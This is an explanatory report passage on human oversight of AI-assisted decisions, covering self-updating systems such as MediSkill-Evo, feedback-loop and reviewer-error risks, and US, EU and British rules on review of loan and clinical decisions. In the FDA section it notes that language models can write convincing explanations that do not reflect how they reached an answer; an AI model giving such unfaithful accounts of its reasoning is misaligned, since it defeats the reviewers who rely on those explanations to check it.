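*From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (Zhu, Liang et al., 2026) describes LOM-action, a system from the Chinese business software company Yonyou. Before making a decision, the system copies part of the company's ontology and updates the copy to reflect current conditions. For example, if shipments through one hub now carry a 12% surcharge, it recalculates the delivery costs in the copy.

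In the proposed update process, the software searches its records for terms, relations and patterns missing from the ontology, such as the name of a new financial measure. It queues each one with its source, and a knowledge manager decides whether to add it. A mistake at this step could affect more decisions than a bad exception, because many decisions may use the same entry. If the manager approved "net sales" as another name for "gross sales", every calculation using either could be wrong.

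The software would choose many of these candidates because they had high confidence scores, so the manager would need to see the underlying records as well as the scores.

Zhu and colleagues tested the simulation on 11 kinds of task, using artificial networks of 20 to 30 items. LOM-action answered 93.8% of 1,100 questions correctly, compared with 80.0% and 80.2% for two general-purpose models. They had trained it on 2,200 examples of the same tasks, while the other models had no such training. They did not test the approval queue and left putting the update process into production for future work.

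### MediSkill-Evo: updates without a clinician's approval

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MediSkill-Evo*, describe an AI doctor that learns from finished cases without retraining its language model. It keeps what it learns in four stores:

- **Clinical skills:** strategies for diagnosis and treatment
- **Process rules:** steps the AI must take or avoid, such as checking for allergies before prescribing
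- **Evidence definitions:** what counts as a fact, so that a missing test result doesn't become a normal one
- **Visual procedures:** how to examine a type of medical image

After each training case, a language model compares what the AI doctor did with the correct answers and proposes changes to the stores. Automatic checks look for leaked answers, unsafe actions and unsupported evidence, and replay the changes on the cases that produced them. Changes that pass go into the next version without a clinician's approval. The researchers freeze all four stores before testing, so every test patient gets the same version.

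The main test used 300 simulated consultations based on US hospital records, with two language models. The table compares MediSkill-Evo with the best of six other systems on each measure:

| | Qwen: MediSkill-Evo | Qwen: best other | DeepSeek: MediSkill-Evo | DeepSeek: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 69.0% | 64.0% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Cases with a critical failure | 16.3% | 28.7% | 33.0% | 47.0% |
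| Share of tests that were unnecessary | 21.0% | 11.8% | 18.3% | 44.9% |

Critical failures fell sharply with both models, but MediSkill-Evo still failed critically in a sixth to a third of cases. With Qwen, it also ordered a larger share of unnecessary tests than any other system. In a separate test on 100 image cases, its best version diagnosed 40 correctly, and the best competing system diagnosed 39.

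These comparisons don't show how much the stores helped, because MediSkill-Evo also considered three possible actions at each step and audited its final plan, which the other systems didn't. Wu and colleagues made a better comparison by turning off stores on 100 text cases. Critical failures fell from 30% with no stores to 13% with all the text-based ones. Removing only the process rules raised the rate to 36%, which suggests that learned strategies can be risky without limits on their use. The researchers ran each version only once, though, so they don't claim to have proved that any store is necessary.

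The same language model that played the doctor also did much of the scoring, and no clinicians checked the scores. The automatic checks have a similar weakness, because replaying a lesson on the case that produced it can't show whether it will help the next patient. Wu and colleagues say that in real use a learned rule should remain advice unless a guideline or expert policy supports it and independent validation justifies enforcing it.

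### When the correction is wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too, and an update can turn one person's mistake into a rule for everyone. Among 1,000 of the bank's loan applications with a 4% chance of an income error, about 40 would contain one. Employees who catch 70% of errors would correct 28 of them. If they also changed 2% of the correct figures, they would introduce about 19 new errors. About 40% of their 47 corrections would therefore be wrong, and making a rule from each would damage the bank's system. A second employee should check each correction independently before anyone drafts a rule.

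Errors that reviewers miss can also get into the system. If an employee accepts a wrong income figure, the bank may later treat it as correct when it retrains the model. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports experiments with images and language in which past model outputs influenced later training data. Retraining could make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. To limit this, a bank could test every new version on a saved set of cases that employees judged without seeing the model's answer.

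### Missing outcomes

Suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 30% chance of getting worse without extra treatment and a 10% chance with it. Doctors give the treatment if a model predicts a risk of at least 20%. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the previous year's results, without recording who received the treatment:

| Year | Predicted risk | Extra treatment? | Patients who get worse |
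|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |

The first model was trained on untreated patients and predicted correctly. The second was trained on patients whom the treatment had helped, so it wrongly rated them as low-risk even without treatment. Doctors then stopped treating similar patients, and 200 more got worse. Both models fitted their training data perfectly. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that performance can worsen in this way even when the methods for fitting the model improve.

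Recording the treatment helps, but doctors may treat the sickest patients first, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can also mislead. If doctors don't know whether the treatment works, the hospital could switch the alert off for a random group of patients. This would be unacceptable if withholding the treatment were likely to cause serious harm.

A lender has the opposite gap, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Overrides can make this worse. If underwriters refuse applicants because of court judgments that aren't in the model's data, the model learns only from people who passed that extra check.

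*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem with unusual data, which included loans that a lender had approved at random. The model improved only modestly when estimates of how some refused applicants would have repaid were added to the training data.

Correcting the evaluation helped more. The corrected method used prior estimates of refused applicants' risk to simulate repayments many times, then measured the model's accuracy across all applicants. When it was used to set the share of applicants accepted, the results suggested a profit gain of about 8%. The method still depends on reasonable estimates for the refused applicants.

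Random approvals provide better evidence, but few lenders have them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that they are very costly, because the lender has to approve risky applicants it would normally refuse.

### When rules and drafts pile up

In the potassium example, the exceptions don't conflict, because the system applies the last rule that matches. But the exception for burst red cells covers only potassium. If the laboratory also comments on magnesium, which burst cells can raise too, it needs a second copy of the exception, and any later policy change has to be made in both copies.

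Two Agent Gym rules could match the same invoice and give opposite instructions, so its software checks new rules for conflicts and lets only one rule act on each part of the output. MediSkill-Evo puts safety rules ahead of advice and uses the more specific rule to settle ties. Both methods can still choose a wrong rule. People can't easily check a large collection, since reading 16,000 rules at one minute each would take 267 hours.

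AI could add rules much faster than a pathologist. If it drafts 200 a day and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours a day. One person working eight hours would have less than two and a half minutes per rule. The hospital should limit the number of drafts to what its reviewers can check, and start with those that address the most serious errors. Meta-predicates could first reject drafts that use the wrong kind of evidence, and a fixed reference like the one in AEGIS could stop small losses from adding up.

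### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Comparing a new exception with stored cases | In routine laboratory use, but the figures cover speed and volume, not accuracy |
| Agent Gym's search for unwanted matches, followed by expert approval | Working code; no results on accuracy |
| A manager's approval of new ontology entries | Proposed |
| MediSkill-Evo's automatic checks | Part of a system tested on simulated patients, but not tested separately |
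| Randomly approved loans | Used to test credit models on real borrowers |
| Second opinions on corrections and limits on AI drafts | Sensible precautions, but none of these studies tested them |

None of these studies put AI-drafted changes into a working hospital or bank and measured the results. A hospital could start by planting faulty drafts to test its approvers, and by running approved drafts in silent mode.

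## What human oversight do United States rules require?

No single federal rule requires a person to review every decision that AI supports. A bank can let software refuse a loan without any employee reading the application. Federal rules do require a clinician to make some decisions, such as a Medicare Advantage plan's refusal of care on medical grounds. In banking, SR 26-2, the regulators' guidance on models, covers checking the model rather than each decision made with it. For most other clinical decisions, federal rules deal with whether a doctor could check the software's advice, and for most other lending decisions, they deal with whether a refused borrower learns the reason.

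### Clinical software outside device regulation

In December 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It isn't meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information.
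3. It is meant to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion is the closest thing to a federal oversight rule for this software, but it applies only to the design. The maker has to give the doctor a way to check the advice, but nobody has to confirm that the doctor checks it. A symptom checker for patients can't qualify because of the third criterion.

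The criteria are binding law. The FDA's interpretation of them is not, and the FDA revised it in January 2026, replacing a 2022 version.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. When only one treatment was appropriate, a maker might have had to list others that no doctor should choose, just to avoid the device rules. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion in such cases, meaning it will choose not to apply those rules, if the software meets the other criteria. Covington gives the example of software that suggests a particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Another example is software that drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as it doesn't analyse the image.

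Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software giving a single recommendation may fall outside the device definition. Covington reads the change more narrowly, as do Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. In their view, the software still fails the third criterion and the FDA is only declining to act. The narrower reading fits the FDA's wording better, but it leaves makers less secure because the FDA could reverse its position without any change in the law. The FDA also does not explain how a maker should show that only one option is appropriate, which could be difficult if two clinical guidelines conflict.

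The FDA treats some risk scores in the same way. In 2022 it said that software was a device if it produced a risk score for a specific disease. It has since deleted that statement and listed several scores that it will not regulate.

It also seems to call for less detail about how software works. Makers should still describe the inputs and the algorithm in plain language, but a summary of the general approach that puts the most useful information first may be enough. A busy doctor is more likely to read a short explanation, but still needs the actual test values and their dates. If the explanation is only "based on potassium and kidney function," the doctor can't tell that the software used last week's potassium result.

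The guidance doesn't specifically address AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Language models raise a particular problem under the fourth criterion because they can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer, so a doctor who checks the explanation may not have checked the basis for the recommendation. The FDA discussed generative AI separately in its August discussion paper.

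### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA has moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. It now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a doctor can review the advice independently. The practical result is much the same, since software for urgent decisions is still a device. The new placement makes more sense, though, because a doctor with no time to read the basis for a recommendation can't review it.

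Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only cited evidence of automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but the newer trials that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice support the general concern about automation bias. There is less evidence that urgency makes reviewers miss more errors.

### Applying the criteria

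Gonzalez and Newberger describe an FDA example of software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours needs FDA review before sale. The table compares that version with the digoxin alert. The assessment of the alert comes from applying the criteria, not from an FDA ruling.

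| Criterion | Digoxin alert | Risk of a heart event within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met; it uses a finished laboratory result | Met, if it uses occasional readings rather than continuous monitoring |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met; it suggests correcting the potassium or starting with a smaller dose | Not met, because the prediction is time-critical |
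| 4. Independent review | Met, if the doctor can see the potassium result, the rule and its medical source, and has time to check them | Not met, because there is too little time |
| **Result** | Probably outside device regulation | Regulated as a device |

The same heart software falls between these two if it predicts risk over a longer period. The FDA doesn't say that this version meets the third criterion, but it won't enforce the device rules against the software. The FDA doesn't specify how long the period must be. Adding genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation would bring the software back under regulation.

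A small update can therefore change a product's legal status. A maker that shortens the prediction period or adds an input should check the product against the four criteria again before release, even if the new version is more accurate.

Regulating software as a medical device doesn't guarantee human review either. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a clinician having to interpret them. The maker had to show the FDA how well the software performed, which may protect patients better than a clinician's hurried approval.

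### Explanations in health records

A separate federal rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to explain the decision-support tools they provide. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the rule in December 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, suppliers had to let certain users see information on how to use a tool, its known risks, and how the supplier maintained and updated it.

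ONC is now withdrawing these requirements. Its new rule, published on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14. It kept a criterion for decision support but cut most of what mattered for oversight. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that suppliers will no longer have to provide the standard facts about each tool, for both rule-based and predictive tools, or meet the risk-management requirements for predictive tools.

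The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals can still demand the information those requirements cover in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little bargaining power. Suppliers that want their software to stay outside device regulation must still show doctors the basis for each recommendation. But that explanation may not cover how the supplier tested the last update, which the hospital's committee needs to know before approving the change.

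### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses a consumer loan, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. If the applicant asks within 60 days, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

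The reasons must accurately describe what the lender considered. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), suggests two ways to find the main reasons when an applicant fails a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. For an invented applicant who scores 529 when the pass mark is 600, the results might be:

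| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 130 | 40 | 145 | 55 |
| Missed payments | 150 | 170 | 20 | 175 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 62 | 72 | 10 | 75 | 13 |
| Existing debt | 115 | 120 | 5 | 130 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 112 | 110 | None | 150 | 38 |
| **Total** | **529** | **602** | | **675** | |

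Income is the first reason under both methods. The age of the oldest account is the second reason under one method but not a reason under the other. The CFPB accepts both methods, so an applicant could get accurate reasons and still not know what would most improve their chances.

If an applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses them, the reasons given must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the underwriter then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's review. The bank therefore needs to record the underwriter's real reasons when the decision is made.

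### Why this isn't a right to human review

If a bank's language model misreads an applicant's weekly wage as a monthly one, the bank may refuse the loan because the applicant's income appears to be below the cut-off. The bank has to disclose income as the reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why income counted against the applicant. A notice that lists only "income" might not reveal the mistake. If the applicant suspects a mistake and complains, Regulation B doesn't require an employee to recheck the payslip.

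The federal credit-reporting law gives the applicant a right to dispute errors only in a credit bureau's report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* notes that the applicant takes such a dispute to the bureau, which didn't make the lending decision. The bank's own software misread the wage, so the bureau's report could be accurate.

### Where the CFPB's rules stand

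In 2022 the CFPB said in a circular that lenders can't use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), covered lenders that use AI and choose reasons from the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

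Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal, because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender can't answer a refused applicant by saying that its model is too complicated to explain. But lenders now have less official advice on how to apply the duty to a model that, unlike a scorecard, has no fixed points for each factor.

The CFPB has also changed Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. The most important for AI ends liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. If a bank's new model refuses more women than the old one, that effect alone no longer breaches Regulation B, though deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in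 for sex still does.

Opponents are challenging the changes in two federal courts. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a case in Washington, DC, and Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* reports that two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. Restoring the old rule would not give applicants a right to human review.

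### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, goes further. It replaces a broad AI law that the state passed in 2024 and postponed, and that never took effect. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about a person, including those on loans, insurance and healthcare.

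A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then ask to see and correct the personal data used, and can request a human review. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) adds that the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the software.

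In Colorado, the applicant with the misread payslip could therefore find the wrong income figure, correct it and ask the bank to reconsider. They couldn't demand a correction to a credit score, because the law excludes scores, predictions and opinions from that right. The bank might argue that its language model falls under the exemption for summarising information for human review, which National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) lists, but that argument would be weak because the model's figure led directly to the refusal.

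The right to review applies only to the extent that review is "commercially reasonable". Rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November list factors such as the possible harm, the cost of the review and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a request must support its decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. A bank would have trouble justifying a refusal if the review only required a $20 payslip check.

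Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at an October hearing disagreed about whether to judge a review by its quality and independence or by whether it changes the outcome. Quality is the better test, because a reviewer may agree with the software because it was right, and a target for changed decisions would encourage reviewers to overturn good decisions.

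The law has large gaps. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* notes that it generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which include most hospitals. It also excludes fraud prevention, so it may not help a customer whose payment the bank blocks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the exemptions and individuals' lack of a right to sue. The new law also drops the old one's annual impact assessments, which might have revealed errors that no customer noticed.

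Enforcement may start late. The AI company xAI is suing to block the law and has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules' adoption, to ask the court to halt it. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The rules also still need a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before they become final.

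### Other state rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person understands the output, considers it with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Otherwise, the company must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Many loan applications will probably fall outside these regulations, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial-privacy law.

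Other state requirements cover narrower areas, such as California's law on insurers' refusals and the terms of Utah's prescribing pilots.

### What the rules test

An organisation can satisfy each kind of rule while its reviewers miss errors:

| What the rule tests | Example | How an error could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Could a reviewer understand the output? | The FDA's fourth criterion | The doctor accepts the advice without reading the basis for it |
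| Did a person take part? | Medicare Advantage refusals | The clinician opens the file but relies on the software's conclusion |
| Does the affected person learn the reason? | Regulation B | The notice says "income" but not which figure the bank used |
| Can the affected person contest the result? | Colorado's law | The person never asks for a review |

The FDA's fourth criterion reduces a company's obligations if a person can review the software's output, and California's privacy regulations do so if a person takes part in the decision. Both give the company a reason to overstate how much its reviewers do, which adds to Ben Green's concern about human oversight requirements. Before accepting the company's account, a regulator could ask for results from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

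A right to contest a decision depends less on how the company describes its own staff, but it can help only the people who use it. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants, ten ask for a review, and reviewers correct seven of those ten errors. The other 93 applicants are still wrongly refused. If several of the seven were refused because their payslips were misread, the bank should search its other refusals for the same mistake.

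## What human oversight do European and British rules require?

Suppose a European bank's language model also misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one. The applicant's yearly income appears to be €10,800 instead of €46,800, and the software recommends refusal. An underwriter looks at the screen for ten seconds and confirms the refusal.

The EU's AI Act covers the design of the software and the people who oversee it, but those requirements don't apply until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version already apply, and they give an applicant extra rights if no person took a real part in the decision.

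### Which systems are high-risk?

The AI Act's oversight rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists uses that normally qualify. They include judging people's creditworthiness (as a bank's loan scorecard does), assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. Software for detecting financial fraud, such as a bank's system for spotting stolen cards, is an exception.

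Most medical AI is high-risk because EU product law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This requirement covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Some software that falls outside US device regulation because a doctor can check its advice could therefore be high-risk in the EU. A simple digoxin rule is probably not AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A more elaborate expert system that draws its own inferences could count as AI.

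The bank's payslip reader is harder to classify. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, so the supplier might argue that the software only reads wages and doesn't judge creditworthiness. The supplier would have to document that assessment before selling the software, and authorities could ask to see it. Accepting the argument would be risky for applicants, because a misread wage can decide the result.

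### What must an overseer be able to do?

Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to do five things:

| The overseer must be able to | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that the language model sometimes confuses weekly and monthly wages |
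| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a tidy summary can contain a wrong income |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what the score predicts and which inputs lowered it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve the applicant despite the score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Suspend the payslip reader after several mistakes and have staff read payslips |

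These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses. It doesn't require a person to approve each loan or diagnosis.

The requirement on automation bias is also hard to test. A supplier could add a warning to the screen and claim to have met it, but a warning may not be enough, since general training in AI didn't stop the Pakistani physicians from following wrong advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which cost more. For a loan system, planted errors would be a reasonable compromise, because the bank already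 knows the right answers.

### What must the hospital or bank do?

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. According to European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough;
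- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier and authorities if it may pose a risk that the Act covers;
- tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

"Support" should include enough time, but the article doesn't specify this and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank could give an underwriter full authority to reject the software's recommendations but expect 300 decisions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. A regulator would have to decide whether the underwriter had adequate support.

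Under the Act, a bank fulfils its basic monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial-services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but how well the monitoring works then depends on how closely bank supervisors examine the oversight of individual loans.

Deployers must also keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Banks keep theirs with the records that financial-services law requires. Six months would often be too short. A hospital investigating a digoxin order from 4 June could find in December that the log had been deleted. The amiodarone fault at Brigham and Women's Hospital lasted more than three years, so six months of logs would have covered only a small part of it.

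The logs may also omit the human reviewer's part in the decision. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each match. It has no such specific requirement for loans, so a log could include the applicant's score but not who confirmed the refusal or how long they took.

A separate duty on staff training already applies to all AI systems, but lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and no longer have to ensure that it reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems is unchanged.

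### When do the rules start?

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, with those for regulated products following a year later. In July 2026, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them:

| System | New start date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

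Systems already on the market by these dates don't have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a bank that starts using a scorecard in November 2027 can keep using it the following year without meeting the new requirements, but redeveloping it could make them apply. This gives the bank a reason to keep the old model even if drift has made it less accurate. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

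The rules for medical devices may change again before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where makers can follow existing product rules instead of parts of the AI Act, provided the product rules protect people at least as well. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change as part of a revision of device law. It would take medical devices out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The July regulation did this for machinery but not for medical devices. If lawmakers adopted the proposal, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and human oversight would depend on device law.

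Technical standards are also late. They matter because a maker that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards as one reason for delaying the rules, and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. But they set fixed start dates, so the rules could begin before all the standards are ready.

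### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's examples include automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

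A company that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Health data have stronger protection. A European service that, like Doctronic's, renewed prescriptions without a physician's review would normally need the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

The AI Act's exception for fraud software doesn't remove these protections, although national law may authorise automated fraud checks with suitable safeguards. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

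### When is a credit score itself a decision?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to show her the data it held about her and to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

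The EU's Court of Justice rejected that distinction in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). Article 22 applies to a decision that is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

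The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to explain the score but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court therefore held that a score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, even if the applicant never objects.

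A bank can't avoid this result just by adding an underwriter who nearly always follows the score. But the ruling doesn't specify how often a lender must follow the score for this result to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. In the earlier example, underwriters refused 400 of the 500 applicants just below the cut-off, and it isn't clear whether 80% would be enough.

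### What must the company explain?

In February 2025 the Court ruled on explanations in Case C-203/22, which concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of which of her personal data the agency had used and how it had used them to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

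Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. The bank could tell our applicant that a yearly income of €10,800 led to the refusal and that €46,800 would have led to approval. The applicant would see the mistake at once, but might miss it in a US notice that lists only "income". If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

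Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a wider Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI, that would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The AI regulation adopted in July didn't change Article 22, and in October 2026 Rijo still described the article as restricting automated decisions.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

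Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. These apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British bank can now automate a loan refusal without showing that automation is necessary for a contract, as long as it provides safeguards. Automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information are still restricted.

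A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when they can still affect it;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
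- consider the relevant data.

The bank has to meet this standard for each decision before applying that decision. Checking a random 10% of decisions doesn't make the other 90% human decisions. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The bank should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

The draft also excludes software that simply applies a rule a person has already set, such as refusing a type of payment card. In our applicant's case, a bank would have only a weak argument that a fixed income cut-off falls under this exclusion, because a language model had worked out the income and a scorecard had assessed the risk.

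If a bank makes a significant decision solely by automated means, it must explain the decision and let the customer comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a loan applicant may need to know which data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The bank must respond to a challenge within a month, or three months if the request is complex. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the software has a fault.

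This guidance is not yet final. The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, had planned to finish it over the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still referred to its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027.

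### The ten-second refusal

Suppose the underwriter never opened the payslip and simply accepted the recommendation. The likely results are:

| Law | What matters | Likely result | What the applicant can request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the underwriter had the competence, authority, support and tools to reject the recommendation | A possible breach if the bank didn't allow time to check | An explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision |
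| GDPR | Whether the underwriter took a real part | Probably solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |
| British law | Whether the involvement was meaningful | Probably not, under the draft guidance, but the bank may automate the decision with safeguards | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |

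If the bank almost always followed an outside agency's score, the SCHUFA ruling could also make that score a decision under the GDPR.

A ten-second review may still be meaningful. An underwriter could properly confirm in that time that an applicant was 17 and too young to borrow, but nobody could compare a payslip, bank deposits and a credit score that quickly. A regulator could check which documents the underwriter opened.

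As under California's privacy regulations, the bank benefits from describing the ten seconds as a real review, because neither the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions nor the British safeguards would then apply to the refusal. An applicant wrongly refused by a careful underwriter could therefore have fewer rights under these rules than one refused by software alone.

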